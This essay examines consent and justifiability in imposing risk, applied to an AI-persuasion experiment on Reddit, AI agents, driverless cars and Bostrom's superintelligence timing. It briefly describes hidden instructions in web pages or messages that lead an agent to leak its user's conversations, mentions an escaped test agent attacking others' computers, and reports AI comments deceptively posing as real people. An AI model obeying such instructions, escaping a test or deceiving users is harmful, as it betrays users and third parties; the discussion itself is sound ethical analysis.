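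In medicine, people can also withdraw their consent. You may leave a drug trial at any time, whatever you signed, whereas you can't take back a car the day after you sell it. People can withdraw their consent to a risk only while somebody can still remove that risk, so the taxi's passengers can do so only until the wheels leave the road.

Actual consent can be explicit, like a signature, or tacit, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out her arm. Tacit consent depends on a convention that both sides know, and without one, silence isn't consent. Hypothetical consent is what someone would have agreed to if you had been able to ask, and doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency. A group gives collective consent through a vote or a representative, and this is supposed to bind members who disagreed.

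Some writers on risk use a looser kind of tacit consent. According to Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering*, they infer that people consent to a new technology if they accept a similar level of risk elsewhere, for example in what they buy. Wong objects that this requires an objective scale for comparing the risks, and that people's values may differ between one part of life and another. It also lets experts consent on everyone's behalf. A more basic problem is that someone who accepts a risk of death to drive to work hasn't agreed to let other people impose the same amount of risk on her for other purposes.

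Hypothetical consent has a different weakness, which Wong also discusses. If you would have agreed to something because there are good reasons for it, those reasons seem to justify it without your imaginary agreement. In the emergency, the patient's likely answer still matters, because it is the best evidence of what she wants. But a laboratory that appeals to what rational people would accept is arguing that the risk is justified, not reporting anybody's wishes. This argument is closer to the idea of principles no one could reasonably reject.

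### An experiment on Reddit

In some cases, the duty to ask is clear and easy to fulfil. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that their accounts commented on 1,061 posts, which the researchers had randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could be tailored to them. In another, the models saw only the post. In the third, a model imitated comments that had won deltas. The researchers discarded posts that users had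 deleted, which left 478. Tailored replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, untailored ones 17 per cent and imitations 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the experiment's accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said that the subject was important and that telling users would have made the study unfeasible. They had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The Decoder reports that the experiment used 1,783 AI comments and that the team later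 decided not to publish.

The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said that researchers must tell participants about a study's risks even if the risks are low. Practice is less strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American regulations let review boards waive consent for some research with no more than minimal risk, and psychologists often deceive their subjects because the truth would spoil the experiment. So secrecy alone doesn't show that a study was wrong.

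The users did not tacitly consent to the study by coming to the forum to have their views challenged, though this is a better defence. They had agreed to hear arguments from other users, under rules that banned AI comments, and would have objected to getting them from a program. If a woman tells a stranger about her own assault because he says he is a survivor too, she has not agreed to confide in a program.

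The researchers could have asked for consent, since they knew which accounts they would reply to and what they planned to do. They could have left out anyone who refused and still run the rest of the study. If asking each person just before replying would have ruined the results, they could have recruited volunteers months earlier without saying when the AI comments would appear. They could also have approached the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who contacted them first. A reader commenting on the article suggested asking the forum's members whether they would accept deceptive posts of this general type. The likelihood that many members would have said no is a poor reason for not asking them.

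### People who never accepted the terms

A person who installs an AI agent at least clicks a button to accept it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can connect to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Signal. The agent can read and send messages, open web pages, use files and keep records of earlier sessions. In one example, a user asks it to summarise recent conversations and draw up a to-do list, and it might then also arrange the meetings and write the follow-up messages.

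Each of those conversations also involves someone other than the user. Suppose Ana texts Ben that she has cancer, and Ben's agent includes this in its summary. The news may then be stored in a transcript she doesn't know about. Jin and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide instructions in a web page or in a message to a public channel, and that an agent that read them might disclose its user's conversation history. Ben accepted that risk for himself when he installed the software, but he could not accept it for Ana.

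Ana accepted some risk when she wrote to Ben, because he could have shown her message to his wife or lost his phone. People who send messages tacitly accept the ordinary ways in which friends store and reread them. But this tacit consent relies on shared expectations, and few people yet expect a friend's phone to contain an AI agent that acts on what they write and that strangers may be able to redirect. Ben can easily solve the problem by asking Ana or by disconnecting the agent from the chats of people he hasn't asked.

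Even the user's own consent may cover less than it seems to. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, discuss a voice actor who lets a company train a text-to-speech system on her recordings so that it can narrate audiobooks. The same system could imitate her making a political endorsement or giving financial advice. She can't foresee everything it might produce, so they conclude that informed consent becomes impossible. This is too strong, because people can consent to uses they can't foresee. Blood donors can authorise any future medical study without knowing what the studies will be, and an actor could knowingly sell the right to use her voice for any purpose. But if she agrees only to audiobooks, she hasn't agreed to the other uses.

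The objection about withdrawal is more damaging. Once a developer has trained a model on someone's data, removing the data's influence is very difficult and may require retraining the model. So the actor can't withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. A company that offers a right to withdraw that it knows it can't honour misinforms people about what they are agreeing to.

The owners of computers that an escaped test agent might attack are in a worse position than Ana, because the developer doesn't know who they are and so can't ask for their consent. The developer could still run the test on machines whose owners have volunteered them. Companies often invite security researchers to attack their systems, but an invitation from one company doesn't give permission to attack another.

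### A veto for everyone

Each patient can have a veto over her own operation because her refusal doesn't stop the surgeon from treating others. But a laboratory can't release a frontier AI model without exposing the people who refused to the risk. Even people who don't use the model could be harmed if it helps someone make a pathogen.

Hansson argues that if everyone affected by a large project has a veto, the project will practically never go ahead. If they don't, the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström), and Hansson thinks we shouldn't call it informed consent.

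Suppose that each of eight billion people would agree to a project with a probability of 0.999999, independently of the others. We should still expect 8,000 refusals. The chance that everyone agrees is

0.999999^8,000,000,000 ≈ e^−8,000 ≈ 10^−3,474

which is zero for any practical purpose. To have even a 50 per cent chance of unanimity, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. In reality people's answers aren't independent, since they talk to each other and read the same news, but a single eccentric is enough to block the project. And more than two billion of the people affected are children, many of them too young to consent to anything.

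Perhaps we should accept the veto and its consequences. We could reserve it for projects that might kill everyone. Häggström worries that a general veto would have halted the technological progress that made people rich, but few projects in the history of technology would have been subject to this narrower one, and railways would not have been among them.

Even a veto limited to very grave risks would sometimes be unacceptable. Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy a country of fifty million people, and the only way to deflect it carries a one-in-a-billion risk of sending it into the oceans and killing everyone. It would be monstrous to let the fifty million die because one man on another continent refused, so consent isn't always necessary. McCarthy reaches the same conclusion in his dissertation, *Morality and Risk* (1995), where he rejects the theory that we may cross another person's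 moral boundary if and only if she consents. Governments also change traffic rules in ways that affect who lives and dies, and hardly anyone thinks each road user must agree first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need for consent comes in degrees. Demanding forms of consent tend to be necessary when an intervention is risky, has large effects and involves controversial values, and when the person carrying it out is unsupervised and has a conflict of interest. All of these conditions apply to a company that may make billions from a frontier model and largely decides for itself whether the model is safe. The case for seeking people's consent is therefore strongest in situations like this, where asking them is least practicable.

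Someone who agrees with Decker might apply the same argument to delay. If AGI would cure diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths, and nobody asked the sick whether they consented. But people don't ordinarily need others' consent to refrain from doing something. A sick man can object if you poison him, but he has no general right to have you endanger his neighbours to find him a cure. This reply relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Someone who rejects that distinction will think both the laboratory and its critics are making a choice for people who haven't agreed to it.

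### The geoengineering parallel

Häggström thinks the closest comparison in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One proposal, injecting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, would affect everyone on Earth, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for geoengineering, researchers should notify and consult the people affected, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent.

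Wong agrees that it is practically impossible to get explicit consent from everyone. Besides the number of people involved, he asks how they could be well informed when the science is so uncertain, and how their agreement could be voluntary when they can't opt out. But he warns against concluding from this that geoengineering is illegitimate. He argues that those who insist on explicit consent assume a particular ideal of democracy, in which people take part directly in the decisions that affect them. Someone who prefers representative democracy might think it enough that people would accept the institutions that decide. On one view he discusses, decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if they are made by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

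Wong is right that there is more than one way to make a decision legitimate. But he treats what justifies imposing a risk on particular individuals as a separate question, and mostly sets it aside. Even a legitimate institution needs a good reason that applies to the people who may be hurt. An elected parliament can have every right to decide where to build a chemical plant and still wrong the family next door by putting it where their house is sure to be poisoned.

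AI companies have a weaker claim to decide for the people they put at risk than a coalition of governments would have if it sprayed sulphates to cool the planet. At least some of the people affected by the spraying would have helped to choose those governments, whereas only shareholders choose a company's managers to represent them. So even the undemanding view that representatives may decide for us gives an AI company no authority to do so. The company would have to get that authority from a government that represents the people at risk.

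That is often feasible for a driverless fleet, because the people its cars endanger mostly live in or near one city, which can hold hearings, set conditions and revoke the permit. Wong makes a similar distinction between geoengineering methods whose immediate effects are mostly local and those, like sulphates, that work through the whole atmosphere. The risks from a frontier model, like those from sulphates, are not confined to one area.

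### Can a majority consent for everyone?

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit projects on this scale, but that AI companies still need democratic consent from the population at large. He points out that their plans would transform the labour market and the rest of society even if nothing goes badly wrong. He thinks this consent would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, and he wrote in 2025 that "we have none of this".

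Voting doesn't always give a majority the right to impose a risk. If two of the taxi's three passengers vote to jump the bridge, the driver still ought to wait. But if the taxi is caught in a flood, and the passengers can either try the damaged bridge or stay where the water is rising, both options endanger everyone. They can take only one, and a vote seems the fairest way to choose. A majority therefore has more authority when no option is safe. Decker would say we are in the flood, because everyone now alive will die without AGI, while his opponents would say we are waiting for a ship to pass. A vote on whether to build AGI would carry more weight if Decker were right, but people would have to settle whether he is before they could rely on the vote.

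A minority sometimes has a claim to its own veto. Amnesty International (2025) states that governments must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to measures that affect their human rights, and that some projects should go ahead only if they agree. IRPP, a Canadian research institute, describes a long-running dispute over what such consent requires. Many Indigenous peoples regard consent as part of their right to self-determination. Canada has feared that a strong version would let them veto mines and pipelines, and has preferred a duty to seek consent without necessarily getting it. Hansson's dilemma about individuals therefore also arises for whole peoples.

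Unanimous consent is easier to get from groups than from individuals because there are fewer of them. If each of the 193 member states of the United Nations had a veto and independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a project, the chance of unanimity would be about 14 per cent. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance, it would be about 82 per cent. Countries do sometimes all agree, and they can bargain over the terms, whereas eight billion people can't. But a government might hold out only to be paid, and a dictator's agreement is weak evidence of what the people he rules would accept. Even if every group agreed, the dissenters within each group wouldn't have consented.

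Collective consent of this kind is therefore better understood as a fair procedure for making decisions when consent is unavailable than as a kind of consent. It can still matter a great deal, because people who had a vote, and whose representatives could have said no, have less to complain about than people whom a company ignored. But it gives them a weaker assurance than a patient has, and it covers only those who took part. An American election can't authorise a risk to Kenyans, for example, though a treaty between the two governments would come closer to doing so.

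Hansson also objects that asking for consent only lets people accept or reject a plan that somebody else has finished. He would rather involve the public earlier, while there are still alternatives to choose from. His point holds for AI too. Whether to release a model is a narrower question than whether to build general-purpose systems or specialised medical ones, and a laboratory could ask the public about release only after it had paid to develop the model.

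### Public support

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

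The statement avoids Hansson's dilemma by not requiring unanimity, though it doesn't specify how much support would be strong enough or in which countries. It rightly requires developers to have public support before they go ahead, instead of letting them continue until the public organises to stop them.

The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes both people who would wait for proof and people who would never build it, and the phrase "proven safe" encourages agreement. Respondents might have divided differently if asked how large a risk they would accept for a cure for cancer. When the Pew Research Center asked a broader question in 2024, 17 per cent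 of 5,410 American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 56 per cent of about 1,000 AI experts.

A poll can't give consent on anyone's behalf, because answering a stranger's question doesn't give anyone permission to do anything. But it can count against a claim that people have already consented. If most people say they would rather wait, it is hard to argue that the public has tacitly accepted the risks of AI just because many people use chatbots and few protest. That argument is weak even without a poll, because presumed consent is most plausible when people can easily opt out, as with organ donation in countries where they can register a refusal. People who give up chatbots lose the benefits but still bear their share of the catastrophic risk.

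The American figures also don't measure the views of the other 96 per cent of the world's population. Pew's result is a reason not to let experts consent for everyone else. Experts may know more about the technology, but they may also care about different things and have more to gain.

### Agreeing to a disputed risk

People may be able to give informed consent to a frontier model even though experts disagree about what would happen. The first volunteers for a new drug are in a similar position, because nobody knows its side effects yet. They can still agree to the unknown risk as long as they know that it is unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that bioethicists take informed consent to be possible when ignorance of side effects results purely from the early stage of the science.

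People deciding whether to accept the risks of a frontier model would need to hear about the disagreement over those risks. Under one common legal standard, a doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. A reasonable person here would surely want to know that informed estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from near zero to double-digit percentages, and why they differ. A laboratory that gave only its own estimate would be disclosing one side of a dispute in which it has a financial interest.

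A drug company can't use the early stage of the science as an excuse if it skipped the animal tests. Similarly, an AI developer can't ask people to accept an unknown danger if it has skipped useful tests or is keeping the results to itself.

Häggström describes an earlier case in which the experts were unsure. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. A farmer in New Mexico could have understood that conclusion, including the doubts, and decided whether it was good enough for him. He never had the chance because the project was secret. If he had said no, respecting his answer would have meant cancelling the test for everyone.

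## Justifiability to each person

A laboratory that can't get everyone's consent can still ask whether it could justify the risk to each person who bears it. Contractualism makes justifiability to each person the test of right and wrong. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody affected could reasonably reject. We apply this test by comparing each person's reasons for objecting to a principle with other people's reasons for objecting to the alternatives, so it doesn't require anyone's actual agreement.

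In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it should do so however many people are watching, because each viewer can complain only about missing fifteen minutes of football. Nobody can object on the basis of the viewers' combined disappointment, since no single person suffers it.

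Jones is already in pain, so we know what his objection is. When an act only risks hurting people, contractualists disagree about what each person may object to.

### Prospects and outcomes

Suppose a government could approve a food preservative that would save each of 300 million people a few hundred dollars a year but also give each an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. Most people would think this a good bargain for themselves. But about 300 people would die, almost certainly between 250 and 350.

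Ex ante contractualists judge the policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Since everyone's prospects improve, nobody can reasonably reject it. Ex post contractualists judge it by what each person ends up with. About 300 people will die, while everyone else will save some money on food. If we compare one of the dead with one shopper at a time, as we compared Jones with one viewer, the policy is wrong.

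In 2003, Elizabeth Ashford showed how much the ex post view might forbid. Planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground. A passenger's interest in flying is weaker than a bystander's interest in staying alive, so it seems that the bystander could reject any principle that permits air travel. Scanlon had claimed that a low probability of harm affects how much care the agent must take, but doesn't weaken the complaint of a person who is eventually harmed. But if her complaint keeps its full strength, it is hard to see why the airline's taking care would be enough to answer it. Scanlon later moved towards the ex ante view.

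Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends that view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child an independent one-in-1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leave the child unharmed. About 1,000 children will die if we use the second, but a parent who cared only about her own child could reasonably choose it. Frick thinks we may give it to all of them, because we can justify this to each child by pointing to that child's own prospects.

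Aaron James also defends an ex ante approach, against the charge that it turns into the cost-benefit analysis contractualists wanted to avoid. The charge has some basis, because ex ante contractualists accept something close to the ex ante Pareto principle, which says, roughly, that we ought to choose an option that is better for each person separately, taking uncertainty into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from little more than this principle, expected utility theory and impartiality. Ex ante contractualists can avoid his conclusion by refusing to rank the combined results for society by their expected utility.

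The difference matters when a policy makes some people's prospects worse. Suppose the preservative endangers only the million people who live near the factory, and each has a 300-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still 300, and the total savings are the same. But the neighbours now bear 300 times the risk for the same few hundred dollars, and if that is a bad bargain for them, they can reject the policy.

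### Victims without names

Frick would not use a vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names we know, because the doctors could not tell those children that it improved their prospects. He therefore thinks the same number of deaths can be permissible when the victims are statistical, meaning nobody can say in advance who they will be, and wrong when the victims are identified.

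Critics find this hard to accept. Suppose a genetic test has already picked out the 1,000 children, but the results are in a sealed envelope. On the doctors' evidence, each child has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, so they are permitted to use the vaccine. They would lose that permission if they opened the envelope, which gives them a reason to leave it sealed, just as Ronnie had a reason not to look inside his revolver. Frick could reply that they should count any evidence they can easily get. That seems right, but it doesn't help a developer who would need expensive research to find out which users a system will harm.

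The ex ante view also seems to permit choosing 1,000 children by lottery for a fatal experiment that would save the rest, since every child has a better chance of living with the lottery than without it. Frick blocks this by requiring us to justify each stage of a plan separately. Once the lottery has picked a child, we would have to justify the experiment to her knowing that it will kill her. With the risky vaccine, we never have to do anything to a child we already know will be a victim.

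In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Sune Holm defends the ex post view as a live option and considers how its supporters can best respond to the problem that it seems to forbid many valuable activities. The doomed were certain to be harmed from the start and the luckless were harmed despite good odds, but both end up dead. One possible response is to point to people who would be harmed if the activity were forbidden. Without aircraft, some people would die because a transplant organ or a rescue team arrived too late, and their objections are as serious as the bystander's. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break a tie between equally serious objections, so air travel might be permissible if it saves more people than it kills. This response helps less with activities that only bring convenience, such as delivering pizza by car.

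The principle of "equal statistical loss" holds that two policies with the same expected number of deaths deserve the same treatment, whether or not we can name the victims. Zameska rejects it in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* because contractualists have to justify their actions to actual people. When a policy is sure to kill somebody, we know that someone will occupy the position of its victim and be owed a justification, even if we don't know who. Zameska gives such positions priority over those that may stay empty because the policy might kill nobody.

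*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why people harmed by useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. A defender might reply that, before anyone is harmed, everyone would want compensation to be available as a kind of insurance. But then a victim would have a claim only if the insurance had been worth its price, whereas her injury seems to give her a claim either way.

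### Driverless cars

The preservative's victims die so that other people can save money. A driverless fleet can be different, because it may protect the same pedestrians it endangers. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the longest record.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. These figures count crashes regardless of fault. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so the figures don't show the reduction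 in deaths alone.

A company's figures about its own product need checking. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study also by Waymo, used similar methods to examine the first 56.7 million miles. It found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no type of crash in which the cars did significantly worse. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for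 human drivers.

The average hides differences between cities. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's own later figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Still, a contractualist could not have justified the risk to someone in Austin by citing the lower crash rate in Phoenix. Averages can also hide differences within a city. Even with a 93 per cent reduction in pedestrian injuries, the cars could often fail to recognise wheelchair users. To justify the fleet to each person, Waymo would need to look for groups at higher risk, but its public figures do not separate pedestrians by age or disability.

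People outside the car also benefit less directly than the people who use it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of crash reports that operators must file with the American government, found that 52.1 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger aboard. Only people outside the car could have been hurt in those crashes. Empty cars also lower the injury rate per crash, because they have nobody inside to injure. Among the 167 crashes in one of Jang's comparisons, 14 per cent of those with an empty car injured someone, compared with 44 per cent of those with an occupied one. Having no driver to injure is good, but it doesn't make a cyclist any safer, so the risk to her should be justified using the figures for cyclists.

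Those figures are per mile, and a fleet may add miles by driving empty between passengers or by attracting people who would otherwise take the bus. But based on Waymo's numbers, its cars would have to drive about thirteen times as far as the human-driven cars they replaced to injure as many pedestrians.

If the figures hold for each group of road users, ex ante contractualists should approve of the fleet, since it makes everyone who walks or cycles near the cars less likely to be hit. They can justify it to each person without trading one person's safety for another's. Ex post contractualists can also approve of it, but with more difficulty. They have to tell a pedestrian whom a Waymo car hit that dozens of other people avoided being hit. She could answer that the company ran her over, whereas without the fleet it would only have failed to protect the others.

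### Equitable systems

Hansson's criterion for mutual risks is also a way of justifying risks to each person. It requires the risks to be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage.

The criterion applies to the whole system, so a person may have to accept a particular risk that doesn't benefit her. Suppose a new bus route makes Maria's street slightly more dangerous, and she never takes that bus. An ex ante contractualist who looked only at the route would have to take her objection seriously. Hansson's criterion is met if she gains from a transport system in which people on other streets bear similar risks for her benefit.

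This view is stricter than the ex ante view because it requires the system to be equitable. Suppose a city kept its driverless fleet out of rich districts while the company was still correcting its worst faults. Residents of poor districts might still be safer than they were with human drivers. Everyone's prospects would have improved, but those residents could fairly object to having the fleet tested in their districts first. They could accept going first if the order had been drawn by lot, or if the rich districts went first with the next technology.

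Hansson's criterion is harder to apply than a comparison of crash rates, because someone has to decide how large the system is. A company would like to count every benefit of modern technology as part of its product's system. Maria's street and her neighbour's are parts of one system because the same council plans both and can move the buses if the burdens become unfair. An AI company and a subsistence farmer don't share a system in this sense merely because a vaccine once saved the farmer's life.

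### Eight billion people

Pedestrians are hit in separate accidents, but some risks are shared. Suppose two projects each impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on each of the eight billion people alive. The risks are independent in the first project, while in the second everyone shares a single risk, so that either everybody dies or nobody does.

| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
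| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |

The number of deaths will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300 if the risks are independent, but either zero or eight billion if the risk is shared.

If a person's prospects are only her chances of living and dying, the ex ante view treats the two projects alike. Everyone has the same objection to both, and both are permissible if the benefit to each person outweighs a one-in-a-million risk.

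An ex post contractualist will object to the independent risks, because thousands of people will certainly die. Her verdict on the shared risk depends on how she weighs complaints that might never arise. If she gives them full weight however unlikely they are, she forbids every act that could kill anyone, and the paralysis problem returns. If she discounts them by the chance that anybody will have them, the shared risk becomes about a million times easier to justify. Zameska's argument also seems to make the shared risk easier to justify, since it will almost certainly have no victims, while the independent risks almost certainly will.

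Discounting in this way has an absurd result when the shared risk is larger. A model with a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone would face a complaint worth only 2 per cent of a death, while a project with the same benefits that is certain to kill exactly one unknown person would face a complaint worth a whole death. Anyone who discounts this way would therefore have to prefer the model, although its expected death toll is 160 million. The ex ante view correctly favours the project, because a 2 per cent chance of death is far more serious for each person than a one-in-eight-billion chance.

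The ex ante view is better suited to the catastrophic risks of frontier models, because everyone is in the same position and no one is sacrificed for the others. It is weaker when harms are spread thinly, because a developer could cite the tiny risk to each user to dismiss the near certainty that thousands will die. The ex post objection is most convincing in these cases, especially if the benefit to everyone else is trivial.

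Neither view so far gives anyone a special reason to object to extinction. Contractualists can't appeal to the total number of deaths, and whether people who don't yet exist can have complaints is a separate problem. But each person alive now has a stronger objection to a one-in-a-million chance of dying along with everyone else than to the same chance of dying alone, because they have more to lose than their own life. If a woman dies of a reaction to the preservative, her children still grow up, her friends remember her and somebody else finishes her research, none of which happens if everyone dies. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on our confidence that others will live on after us.

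### Bostrom's surgery

Decker's defence of AGI depended on a claim about what it would do for the people it endangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for that claim in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

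He considers only the interests of people who are alive now. On average, he assumes, they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it will cure ageing and disease, and everyone's risk of death will fall to that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the probability that it goes badly. Launching it immediately gives people more expected years than never launching it if

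(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The 1,400 years are speculative, but the cut-off can be high even if they are unlikely. Suppose that a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of delivering them and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the cut-off is still 77 per cent. But if superintelligence would add only twenty years, launching it is worthwhile only when the risk is below a third.

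Bostrom notes that *x* in the model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Critics have pointed out that a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years would then be as good as one with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone. It would pass the test, because each person could expect 56 years on average (4 per cent of 1,400). Hardly anyone would think it permissible to kill 7.7 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. An ex post contractualist can explain why, but an ex ante contractualist who measured people's prospects only in expected years would have to accept the launch, provided that the victims were chosen at random in the launch itself.

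The comparison with surgery is also misleading because launching superintelligence is like operating on eight billion people at once, many of whom are healthy and could safely wait for a better surgeon.

### Who can afford to wait

A person's age makes little difference to the risk they should accept if the only alternative is never to launch the AI. On Bostrom's assumptions, a child with 70 years left should accept a risk of up to 95 per cent, and a man with four years left should accept up to 99.7 per cent. But age makes a great deal of difference if people can wait, as Bostrom recognises.

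In his model of waiting, the risk of catastrophe falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. If *m*₀ is the annual risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, his formula for the best date implies that we should launch once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

For someone with an average of 40 years left, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 0.025. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but the average person would have about the same chance of dying before she could benefit. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, reaching the threshold takes a little over nine years.

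The same formula gives different results for different people. A man with four years left to live has an *m*₀ of 0.25, so he should want to launch at a risk of 70 per cent. A healthy woman of twenty already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring. For her, *m*₀ equals *m*₁ and the threshold is zero, so she should prefer to wait at least until she is older.

Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent, and ten years of research would reduce it to 7 per cent. Waiting would raise the woman's chance of surviving to enjoy a successful launch from 80 to about 92 per cent, but lower the man's from 80 to about 8 per cent. This makes it harder to use ex ante contractualism against a quick launch, because the man seems to lose more by waiting than the woman would lose by not waiting. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worse off would favour an even earlier date, since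 the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

One answer again relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The woman's objection that others might kill her can be stronger than the man's objection that they didn't save him, even though she has less at stake. Without that distinction, Bostrom's argument is much harder to resist.

Attitudes to risk also differ. Expected utility theory weights a long life by *p*, the chance of getting it, but the philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may be more cautious and give good outcomes less weight than their probability. If she uses *p*² and values death now at zero, the condition for launching now instead of never becomes

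(1 − *x*)² × 1,400 > 40

and the cut-off falls from 97 to 83 per cent. So moderate caution doesn't defeat Bostrom's simple model. It matters more when waiting is possible. For the woman of twenty, waiting ten years increases the value of the gamble by about 15 per cent if she uses *p*, and by a third if she uses *p*².

Buchak also proposes that people who take risks on behalf of others should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless they know the other person's actual attitude. A laboratory knows the attitudes of almost none of the people it endangers, so it should not assume they are as bold as its founders. The rule is less helpful when caution could mean either delay or haste, as it could for the dying man.

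Johanna Thoma has argued that caution makes less sense for designers and regulators responsible for many separate gambles than for a person who faces only one. Like the long-run argument for adding up totals, her argument gives a regulator of driverless cars a good reason to set aside each pedestrian's dislike of gambling, but it gives no such reason to a government deciding about superintelligence.

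Expected years also leave out much of what people want. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentioned happy lives for their children, a world they understand, and the world not ending. Bostrom's paper discusses the first. He grants that an old person may prefer a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, but thinks that young people's concern for their parents roughly balances this. That seems doubtful, since many parents would refuse to let anyone gamble with their children's lives to extend their own. His argument also doesn't apply to the wish that humanity continue, which people of any age can have.

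In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the conclusion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent and reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing. Bostrom summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks we should reach AGI quickly but then pause, often for months or a few years, because researchers will learn fastest once they can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or become permanent. In the forum version of the paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors would have to be considered. A laboratory therefore could not cite his 97 per cent figure to defend releasing a system it had not yet studied.

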